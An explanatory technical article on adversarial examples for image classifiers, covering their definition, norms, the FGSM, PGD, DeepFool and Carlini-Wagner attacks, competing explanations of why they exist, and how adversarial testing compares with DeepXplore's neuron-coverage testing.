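# Adversarial examples for image classifiers, and how testing with them compares with DeepXplore's coverage-guided testing

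## What an adversarial example is and what it means to test a classifier

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that an image classifier assigns it to the wrong class although a person still sees the same thing. Security researchers study such images as a means of attack. In adversarial testing, testers run the attack on images whose classes are known and count how many the classifier then gets wrong. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses adversarial testing as a baseline for its own method, which searches for images that activate idle parts of a neural network and that several networks classify differently.

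### The classifier as a function

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour. Most files store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is white. An image classifier is a function that takes this list, written *x*, and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "frog" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

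A neural network computes this function in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, very often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's output, or activation, which becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. The image classifiers that Pei and colleagues tested ranged in size from 52 neurons to 94,059 in ResNet50, a network for photographs.

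Training sets the weights using a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. For the image above, the loss is 0.17 if the image really shows a cat and 2.17 if it shows a dog.

Each training step calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, with the image held fixed. These derivatives form the training gradient, and shifting the weights a little in the opposite direction lowers the loss. The input gradient instead holds the weights fixed and consists of the derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. For example, suppose a neuron computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with weights 2 and −1 and pixel values 0.5 and 0.3. The derivatives of its output with respect to the weights are the pixel values, 0.5 and 0.3, while those with respect to the pixels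 are the weights, 2 and −1.

In a deep network, backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule layer by layer. The input gradient has one entry for every pixel value, which shows whether to brighten or darken that pixel to raise the loss. A tester can also compute the input gradient of a single neuron's output instead of the loss, as DeepXplore does. Either way, the tester needs access to the network's weights and internal values, called "white-box" access.

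Three public datasets recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits from 0 to 9 as grey images of 28 × 28 pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, among them frogs, ships and trucks.
- ImageNet holds more than ten million photographs that people labelled by hand; the usual classification task has 1,000 classes.

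### The formal definition

Start from a seed, an image *x* whose true class is *y*. Add a perturbation δ, a list of changes with one entry for every pixel value. The sum *x* + δ is an adversarial example for the classifier *f* if it meets two conditions:

$$\|\delta\| \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \arg\max_j f_j(x+\delta) \ne y$$

The first condition keeps the perturbation small. The norm ‖δ‖ is a single number for its overall size, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size the tester permits. The second condition requires the class with the highest score to differ from *y*. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives nearly the same definition. In practice, *x* + δ must also be a valid image, with every pixel value within the allowed range.

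A seed that the classifier already gets wrong meets both conditions with no perturbation, so the count of adversarial examples depends on how researchers treat such seeds. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers often require a correctly classified seed, but that some count any altered image whose prediction differs from the seed's.

Two norms are in common use for images. The max norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, in other words ordinary distance extended to many dimensions. Both belong to one family, for which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives the general formula:

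$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting *p* = 2 yields the Euclidean norm. As *p* grows without limit, the largest change swamps all the others and the formula approaches the max norm. An image of four pixels is enough to show how the two differ:

| Change to the four pixels | Max norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.03, +0.03, +0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| +0.06, 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
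| +0.03, 0, 0, 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A max-norm limit of 0.03 allows the first and third perturbations but not the second, while a Euclidean limit of 0.06 allows all three. A max-norm limit lets an attack change every pixel at once, as long as no single change is large, and the gap between the two norms grows with the size of the image. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.03 gives a max norm of 0.03 but a Euclidean norm of 0.84.

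ε has no natural value either. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used 0.007 to alter an ImageNet photograph, which was the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on the scale their network used. On MNIST they used 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white. They justified this on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read digits altered by that much. A count of adversarial examples therefore means little unless it is reported with the norm and ε.

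An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class *t* in advance, and the classifier must predict *t*. A targeted attack is harder because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but an untargeted success may produce a class other than *t*.

There are also two ways to pose the search itself, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets side by side. One fixes ε and looks, within that limit, for the perturbation that raises the loss most:

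$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here *J* is the loss and θ is the weights. The other kind of search sets no limit and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The first kind, run over a whole test set, gives robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still gets right after the attack at that ε. The second kind gives a distance for each image, and testers can report the average or median.

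The second condition in the definition assumes that *x* + δ still belongs to the seed's class, *y*, though nobody has looked at *x* + δ to confirm this. Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume that a change that is small under the chosen measure leaves the true class unchanged, so the classifier has no good reason to change its prediction. This is hard to dispute for a change of one brightness step in 255, but researchers have had doubts about larger values of ε. A norm also only approximates what people notice. Moving a digit one pixel sideways changes many pixel values by almost the full range, yet hardly anyone would see the difference. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* concedes that such distances do not adequately measure visual similarity, but uses them because researchers can work on the simplified problem.

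### What a test consists of

A test of ordinary software consists of an input and an expected output to compare with the actual output. Testers usually also measure how much of the program a set of tests exercises.

A tester needs some way to decide whether a program's output is right. Software engineers call this a test oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace to William Howden in 1978. In one of their examples, a program squares its input, so the oracle only has to check that the output equals the input times itself. Most programs have no check this simple. Barr and colleagues describe the oracle as the bottleneck of automated testing. By the time of their paper, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating inputs automatically, but a generated input doesn't come with its correct output, and where no specification exists,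 a person has to check the outputs by hand.

Expected outputs are especially hard to specify for image classifiers, because nobody can write down a rule that decides from pixel values whether a picture shows a cat. Testers instead rely on labels that people attached to the images beforehand. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, name the cost and labour of collecting these labels as one of the obstacles to testing such models. An adversarial example is a new image, so it has no such label. Adversarial testing gives it the label of its seed image, relying on the definition's assumption that the perturbation does not change the correct label. This requires no new labelling, and the label remains correct as long as the perturbation is small enough.

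Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make a classifier fail, which simply trying more images does not do. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting even one failure, so it is almost impossible to tell this system from one that never fails. A strong attack may find the failure.

For ordinary programs, testers measure how much their tests exercised by code coverage, the share of statements, branches or paths that ran during testing. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program whose faulty line runs only when the input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. An input of that length has more than four billion possible values, so random tests will almost never reach the fault. But a coverage report will show that the line never ran, so the tester knows where to look.

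Line coverage does not show which of a neural network's behaviors have been tested. The network's code is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple functions, and every image passes through all of it. The rules that distinguish a cat from a dog are in the weights, which are data, not code. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of their networks and recorded which lines of the Python code for training and testing were executed. Line coverage was 100% for every network, and for most of them a single input was enough to reach it.

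Pei and colleagues also computed neuron coverage on the same ten inputs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one input drives above a threshold, here 0.75 after rescaling each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. It was between 25.7% and 33.1% for the three MNIST classifiers and at most 1.5% for the three ImageNet classifiers. They conclude that neuron coverage is a significantly better metric than code coverage of how thorough a set of tests is. The comparison is decisive evidence against code coverage, since a measure that reaches its maximum after ten images, or one, cannot distinguish a careful test set from a careless one. It is weaker evidence for neuron coverage. A figure of 1.5% can rise as tests are added, which a useful metric requires, but it remains open whether the tests that raise it also find more faults.

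### From the discovery to DeepXplore

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in deep image classifiers and coined the term. They searched for the smallest perturbation, in the Euclidean norm, that would move an image into a class of their choosing. On ImageNet the changes were too small to see, and a series of unrelated photographs were all classified as "ostrich". Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including some trained on different data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, credit Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in the same year, and point to attacks on simple spam filters as far back as 2004. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search with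 the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one input gradient per image. By 2017 Pei and colleagues could treat adversarial images as an existing form of testing, and they raised two objections to it. Such images activate few neurons that random test images do not, so in their view they expose only one type of error. The perturbations also have to stay invisible, because a person would have to check the label again after any visible change. With DeepXplore, they tried to remove both limits by making neuron coverage a goal of the search and by using disagreement between networks, instead of the original image's label, to detect errors.

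## How one gradient step produces an adversarial image

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value of a seed by the same small amount, ε. The input gradient determines whether each value goes up or down. The method uses a simple property of weighted sums, so it is easiest to derive for a classifier that computes only a weighted sum.

### The linear case

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. The result is a score, *w*·*x*. If the score is positive the prediction is class A, and if it is negative, class B. Adding a perturbation δ to the image gives

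$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta$$

The last term is a sum of separate products, $w_i\delta_i$, one for each pixel value. Under a max-norm limit each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever happens to the other pixels, so an attacker can maximise the products one at a time. The best choice is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative, which is δ = ε·sign(*w*). Each product then equals $\epsilon|w_i|$, and the score rises by

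$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where *n* is the number of pixel values and *m* is the mean absolute weight. An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts the same perturbation.

The limit ε on the change to each pixel stays the same as the image grows, but the sum gains more terms. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this difference. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the score moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In logistic regression, which converts the score directly into a probability, a score of −5 means 99.3% confidence in class B. After the step, the score is 5.5 and the classifier is 99.6% confident in class A.

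Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by 0.007, about half the products are positive and half negative, and they nearly cancel. The change in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of ε × 0.01 × √*n*, or about 0.03. The chosen perturbation moves the score √*n* times as far as typical noise does, which is 388 times for the photograph and 28 times for an MNIST digit.

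With 150,528 dimensions, a random push almost never points even roughly in the harmful direction, though in two or three dimensions it often does. Moving the score by 5 through coin tosses would take a result more than 180 standard deviations from the average. A tester could therefore add random noise to a photograph millions of times, see the same prediction every time, and still not know that a perturbation with the same max norm reverses it.

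### From a linear score to a network

A deep network is not a linear function of the pixels, but over a short distance its loss is approximately linear:

$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, now stands where the weights stood, so the same argument gives the best perturbation. This is FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

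A program carries it out in five steps:

1. Run the seed forward through the network and compute the loss for the label *y*.
2. Run backpropagation all the way to the pixels, with the weights fixed, to get one derivative for each pixel value.
3. Replace each derivative by its sign: +1, −1 or, rarely, 0.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the seed.
5. Clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

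Four pixel values, with ε = 0.007, show what happens:

| Seed value | Derivative of the loss | Sign | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.8 | +1 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 0.500 | 0.0001 | +1 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 0.300 | −0.02 | −1 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| 0.998 | 0.05 | +1 | 1.005 | 1.000 |

The first two values change equally, although the loss is 8,000 times as sensitive to one as to the other. Under the max norm, leaving a pixel unchanged doesn't allow larger changes elsewhere. Under a Euclidean limit, the best step is instead proportional to the gradient itself. Tanay and Griffin (2016) use this version in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

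*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used collection of attack programs, lists clipping pixel values to the valid range as a separate option. Clipping matters most on MNIST, where most pixels are already fully black and cannot get darker.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds exactly the perturbation that increases the loss most without changing any pixel by more than ε. The gradient of the loss is the weight vector multiplied by a number that depends on the label and the classifier's confidence, and taking the sign discards the size of that number. For a deep network, how well FGSM works depends on how closely a linear function approximates the loss over a distance of ε, and attacks that take many smaller steps usually do better.

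A targeted attack needs two alterations. The chosen wrong class *t* replaces *y*, and the plus sign becomes a minus, because the attacker now wants a low loss for *t*, not a high loss for *y*:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

With two classes, a step towards a chosen class is the same step as before. With more than two it can differ, and some targets are much harder to reach than others. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a single gradient step towards a chosen class on images of pure random noise, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. It succeeded every time for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and averaged 75.3% over the ten classes. They expected lower rates on tasks with more classes, since a step towards one class can accidentally raise the score of another. Random noise has no true class, so these images are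 not adversarial examples as defined earlier, but the differences between targets are still informative.

### The label in the formula

The loss depends on *y*, so an untargeted FGSM attack needs a label. In adversarial testing, the tester uses the seed's label to compute the gradient and again to judge the prediction on the altered image.

An attacker without labels can use the model's own prediction in place of *y*. If the model classifies the seed correctly, the prediction matches the label and the result is the same. If the model misclassifies the seed, the step differs from the one computed with the true label, and in a two-class linear task it is the exact opposite. Suppose a classifier reads a handwritten 3 as a 7. With the true label, FGSM lowers the score for 3 and the mistake remains. With the prediction, FGSM pushes the image away from 7, possibly back to 3, and a tester who counts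 changed predictions would record that correction as a failure.

The substitution affects only the seeds the model already misclassifies, which are very few for a good MNIST classifier. It has a larger effect on what the tester can conclude, because an attack on unlabelled photographs can show that a small alteration changed the prediction, but not which of the two predictions is correct.

### What the attack did in 2014

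Goodfellow and colleagues reported four error rates, all on test images after one FGSM step:

| Images | Classifier | ε | Error | Mean confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

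The softmax classifier computes its class scores from the pixels with no layers in between. In a maxout network, each neuron computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. The gradient step raised the logistic regression's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With only two classes, guessing would be wrong half the time, so a 99% error rate means that the step reversed nearly every correct answer.

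Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original correctly, but labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after a step of 0.007 was applied to the image. The figure shows the perturbation as coloured static between the two photographs, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* is amplified for display.

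The panda example shows that an invisible change can be enough to cause a misclassification, but one photograph can't give an error rate. The MNIST error rates in the table come from changes about 36 times as large, which people can see. For CIFAR-10, preprocessing had left the pixel values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of that standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from black to white.

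### Whether linearity is the cause

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks allows adversarial examples to sit in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. Engineers prefer nearly linear neurons because they are easier to train. One common neuron, for instance, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so its output is linear on either side of zero.

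They had other evidence besides the attack itself. When they varied ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the class scores followed nearly straight lines and the wrong prediction held over a wide range. This would not happen if adversarial images lay only in scattered pockets. They also attacked a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear classifier that is confident only near a learned centre. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered MNIST digits, but its mean confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Averaging twelve maxout networks hardly helped. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of images made to fool all twelve, so the quirks of individual networks cannot be the main reason for the errors.

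This is good evidence against the pockets explanation, but weaker evidence that linearity is the cause, because any smooth function looks linear close up and the rival explanations also predict that a gradient step will work. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) raises multi-step attacks as a further difficulty. If the loss were linear throughout the permitted region, its gradient would be the same everywhere and a second step would not improve the attack, but in practice extra steps help a great deal.

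Tanay and Griffin object to the argument from dimensions. The change in the score grows with *n*, but so does the score, and their ratio stays constant if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Making the classifiers fail on 99% of the test digits took a Euclidean perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack, although they had 50 times as many pixels.

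They also constructed a linear task with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives the left half weights near 0 and the right half weights near 1. An FGSM step of 0.007 moves the score by 0.007 × 5,000 = 35, but the boundary is 2,500 away. An attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey to reach it, and by then a person can't tell the class either.

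The formula ε*mn* is correct, but it leaves out the score's initial distance from the boundary. Tanay and Griffin centre their own account on that distance. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a boundary can tilt along a direction of little variation without changing many predictions. Take images of two pixels in which the first is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the second is always 0. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) both classify every such image correctly. An attacker needs an ε of 1 to reach the boundary with the first set of weights, but only 1/11 with the second, because the useless second pixel now has a large weight.

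Nearly flat directions give almost the same result. In one of their calculations, the variance of the images is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the nearly flat direction changes only 0.2% of the predictions, but brings a typical image about six times closer to the boundary. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrates the effect on real 3s and 7s, using a series of linear classifiers that perform identically on natural digits but become steadily easier to attack.

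These demonstrations prove that a classifier's accuracy does not determine its vulnerability, but they don't prove that ordinary training tilts boundaries in deep networks. Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting and found that regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, controlled it in their linear classifiers. However, Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported that dropout, a common regularisation method for deep networks, did not significantly reduce vulnerability.

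Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the sensitive directions are not useless at all. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature *f* is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted perturbation:

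$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In training, a classifier learns any feature that helps it classify images. If some of these features are faint patterns that people do not notice, an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation.

Their main experiment distinguishes this account from tilting. They took training images, chose a random target class for each, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network predicted the target, and relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout, with a picture of a dog labelled "ship". A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where chance is 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. If the perturbations exploited only meaningless directions,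 the network would have learned nothing about real images. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong target, so any features a person could see pointed to the wrong class, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

This is the strongest result in the dispute, because it is hard to explain unless the perturbations carry real information about the classes. It is less clear what that information consists of. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that much of it is small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns peculiar to the dataset. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out other causes, and cite adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network learns nothing useful.

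Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. If it did, they concluded that the attack had altered a feature of the data. If it didn't, they concluded that it had exploited a "bug" in one set of weights. At very small ε, a sizable share of the successful attacks exploited bugs, but beyond a certain ε most altered features.

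Crawford and colleagues repeated a second 2019 experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove fragile features from the training images so that ordinary training would produce a robust network. At a max-norm ε of 8/255, the network trained on the filtered images had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly on attacked images. Crawford and colleagues traced the gap to fragile features that the filtering had left in.

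Another recent explanation is that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to represent 100 features with only 20 neurons. The networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure.

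Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained purely linear networks on an artificial task. When the middle layer had as many neurons as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer neurons, the attacks worked and closely followed the directions predicted from the overlaps between features. Both networks were linear, so linearity alone cannot explain the difference, which supports Tanay and Griffin's objection. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while the arrangement of the features determines which directions are sensitive.

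Their results on image classifiers are more mixed. In a CIFAR-10 network with only two neurons before its ten outputs, the overlaps predicted the pattern of the attacks with a correlation of 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly. With ten neurons, accuracy rose to 89.3% but the correlation fell to 0.16. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

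Salvatore and colleagues also study high-dimensional geometry, but they measure the network instead of the image. Starting from random noise, they followed the gradient until a classifier was more than 90% confident in a given class, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For a standard ImageNet network, they found over 130,000 of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. If the region for every class extends in nearly all of the space's dimensions, every image lies close to every wrong class.

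Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional class regions, down to about 250 dimensions of 3,072. This is a correlation, and training against attacks could produce both the robustness and the lower dimension. In the simplified mathematical model, the squared Euclidean distance from a random image to a class region drops from about 500 to about 50 as the region fills the space. That is still much larger than the squared distance of about 3 that a CIFAR-10 attack with an ε of 8/255 can cover. The distances measured in real networks, however, do fall towards zero.

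Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (July 2026) lists local linearity, boundary geometry and non-robust features as possible explanations, then investigates another, directions that a layer's weights shrink almost to zero.

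## Stronger attacks and what a failed attack shows

FGSM uses only the gradient at the seed, but in a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves away from the seed. Stronger attacks take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each one. Some search for the highest loss within a fixed ε, and others search for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Both kinds can fail on a network that has adversarial examples, so a tester who finds none has to ask whether the network is robust or the attack was weak.

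### Many steps within a fixed limit

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with a small step α:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big), \qquad x^{(0)} = x$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves an image that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under the max norm, projection moves each pixel value separately to the nearest value within ε of its seed value. Pixel values must also stay between black and white. Under the Euclidean norm, projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε, so a perturbation of length 2ε has every entry halved.

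Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one brightness level out of 255 per step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 for an ε of 8 levels. They compared this basic iterative method with FGSM on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at an ε of 2 levels, but raising ε to 32 hardly lowered it further. The iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at every ε below 48. They explain that one large step adds noise of size ε to the image, while small steps produce much finer perturbations.

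In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the same update and called it projected gradient descent (PGD), its name in optimisation theory. They started it from a random image in the permitted region instead of from the seed, so a tester can run the attack from several random starts and count a success if any run succeeds.

Take one pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, with ε = 8/255 and a step of 2/255. In units of 1/255 its seed value is 100, so it may range from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103:

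| Step | Value before | Sign of the derivative | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | +1 | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | 105 | +1 | 107 | 107 |
| 3 | 107 | +1 | 109 | 108 |
| 4 | 108 | +1 | 110 | 108 |
| 5 | 108 | −1 | 106 | 106 |
| 6 | 106 | −1 | 104 | 104 |

The derivative can change sign at the fifth step because it depends on the whole image, and the other 3,071 values have also been changing. With a positive derivative at the seed, FGSM would have set this value to 108 and left it there.

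Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on PGD images to make it resistant. It classified 87.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The network and the permitted region stayed the same, so the drop of about ten points from FGSM to 20-step PGD is due entirely to the better search. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the attack and its settings.

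Restarts also strengthened the attack. On a similarly trained MNIST network, with an ε of 0.3, 40 steps from one random start left accuracy at 93.2%, and 20 starts lowered it to 90.4%. Twenty starts of 100 steps each, or 2,000 gradients per image, lowered it to 89.3%.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images to see whether more starts would find a much higher loss. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on the gradient of the loss would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks, but it was unreliable for other people's, some of which looked robust to PGD only because their gradients were useless to the attack.

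### The smallest perturbation that changes the class

For a target class *t*, the 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues minimises

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + J(\theta, x+\delta, t)$$

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Their tool was box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses a series of past gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, and that holds each variable within fixed limits. The constant *c* sets the weight of the perturbation's size against the loss. If *c* is too large, the image stays close to the seed and keeps its class. If *c* is too small, the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. The attack therefore repeats the whole minimisation for several values of *c*.

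DeepFool, a later untargeted attack, does not use *c*. It treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, takes it, and repeats until the network's predicted class changes. For a linear score *w*·*x*, the shortest Euclidean step to the boundary is −(*w*·*x*)*w*/‖*w*‖². With weights 2 and −1 and pixel values 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.7. The step changes the pixels by −0.28 and +0.14, which brings the score to zero.

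Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the weighted sum but rebuilt most of it. Their Euclidean attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here *c* multiplies the other term, so a larger *c* now gives more weight to changing the class. $Z_i$ is the score for class *i* before softmax. The function *f*, often called a margin loss, measures how far the target's score is below the highest score among the other classes. If the scores are 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog", and the target is "dog", *f* is 2. Once the score for "dog" matches the highest other score, *f* is zero. With κ = 0 it cannot fall any lower, so the search then only works to shrink the perturbation. With κ = 5, the search would continue to push up the lead of "dog" until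 it reached 5, which produces a more confident mistake.

They compared seven versions of *f*. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, cross-entropy led to perturbations about 25% larger than the margin loss did. They traced the difference to softmax. Near the seed, the target's probability is almost zero and barely changes when the pixels do, so *c* must be enormous for the search to change the image. Closer to the boundary, the gradient is hundreds of thousands of times larger, and the same *c* makes the loss outweigh the term that keeps the perturbation small. The raw scores change much more evenly, so one value of *c* can work for the whole search.

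Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step disturbs optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Putting the clipping inside the formula creates flat areas, where a pixel far above 1 has a derivative of zero and never comes back. Carlini and Wagner instead changed the variable:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays valid whatever value the search gives $w_i$. A $w_i$ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5 (mid-grey), 2 gives 0.982, and −2 gives 0.018.

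The remaining choice is *c*. Suppose the target trails by 2, and moving a distance *d* in the best direction reduces the gap by 4*d*. The search then minimises *d*² + *c*(2 − 4*d*) until the gap closes at *d* = 0.5. With *c* = 0.1 the minimum is at *d* = 0.2, where the target still trails by 1.2 and the attack fails. The smallest *c* that closes the gap is 0.25. Larger values also work in a real network, but the first steps then go in whichever direction closes the gap fastest, regardless of distance, and the perturbation usually ends up larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to look for the smallest *c* that succeeds, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. For each image and target they tried 20 values of *c* with 10,000 gradient steps per value, although 1,000 steps nearly always came close to the final result.

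The max norm needed a different objective because it depends only on the largest pixel change, so its gradient is zero for all other pixels. If two pixels have nearly equal changes, the search alternates between them, reducing one change while the other grows. The max-norm version therefore penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks needed much smaller changes to the image than earlier attacks did. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images was 0.85 for DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner reduced it to 0.17 by attacking every wrong class and keeping the nearest adversarial example. On ImageNet, their max-norm attack could make the classifier output any class they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

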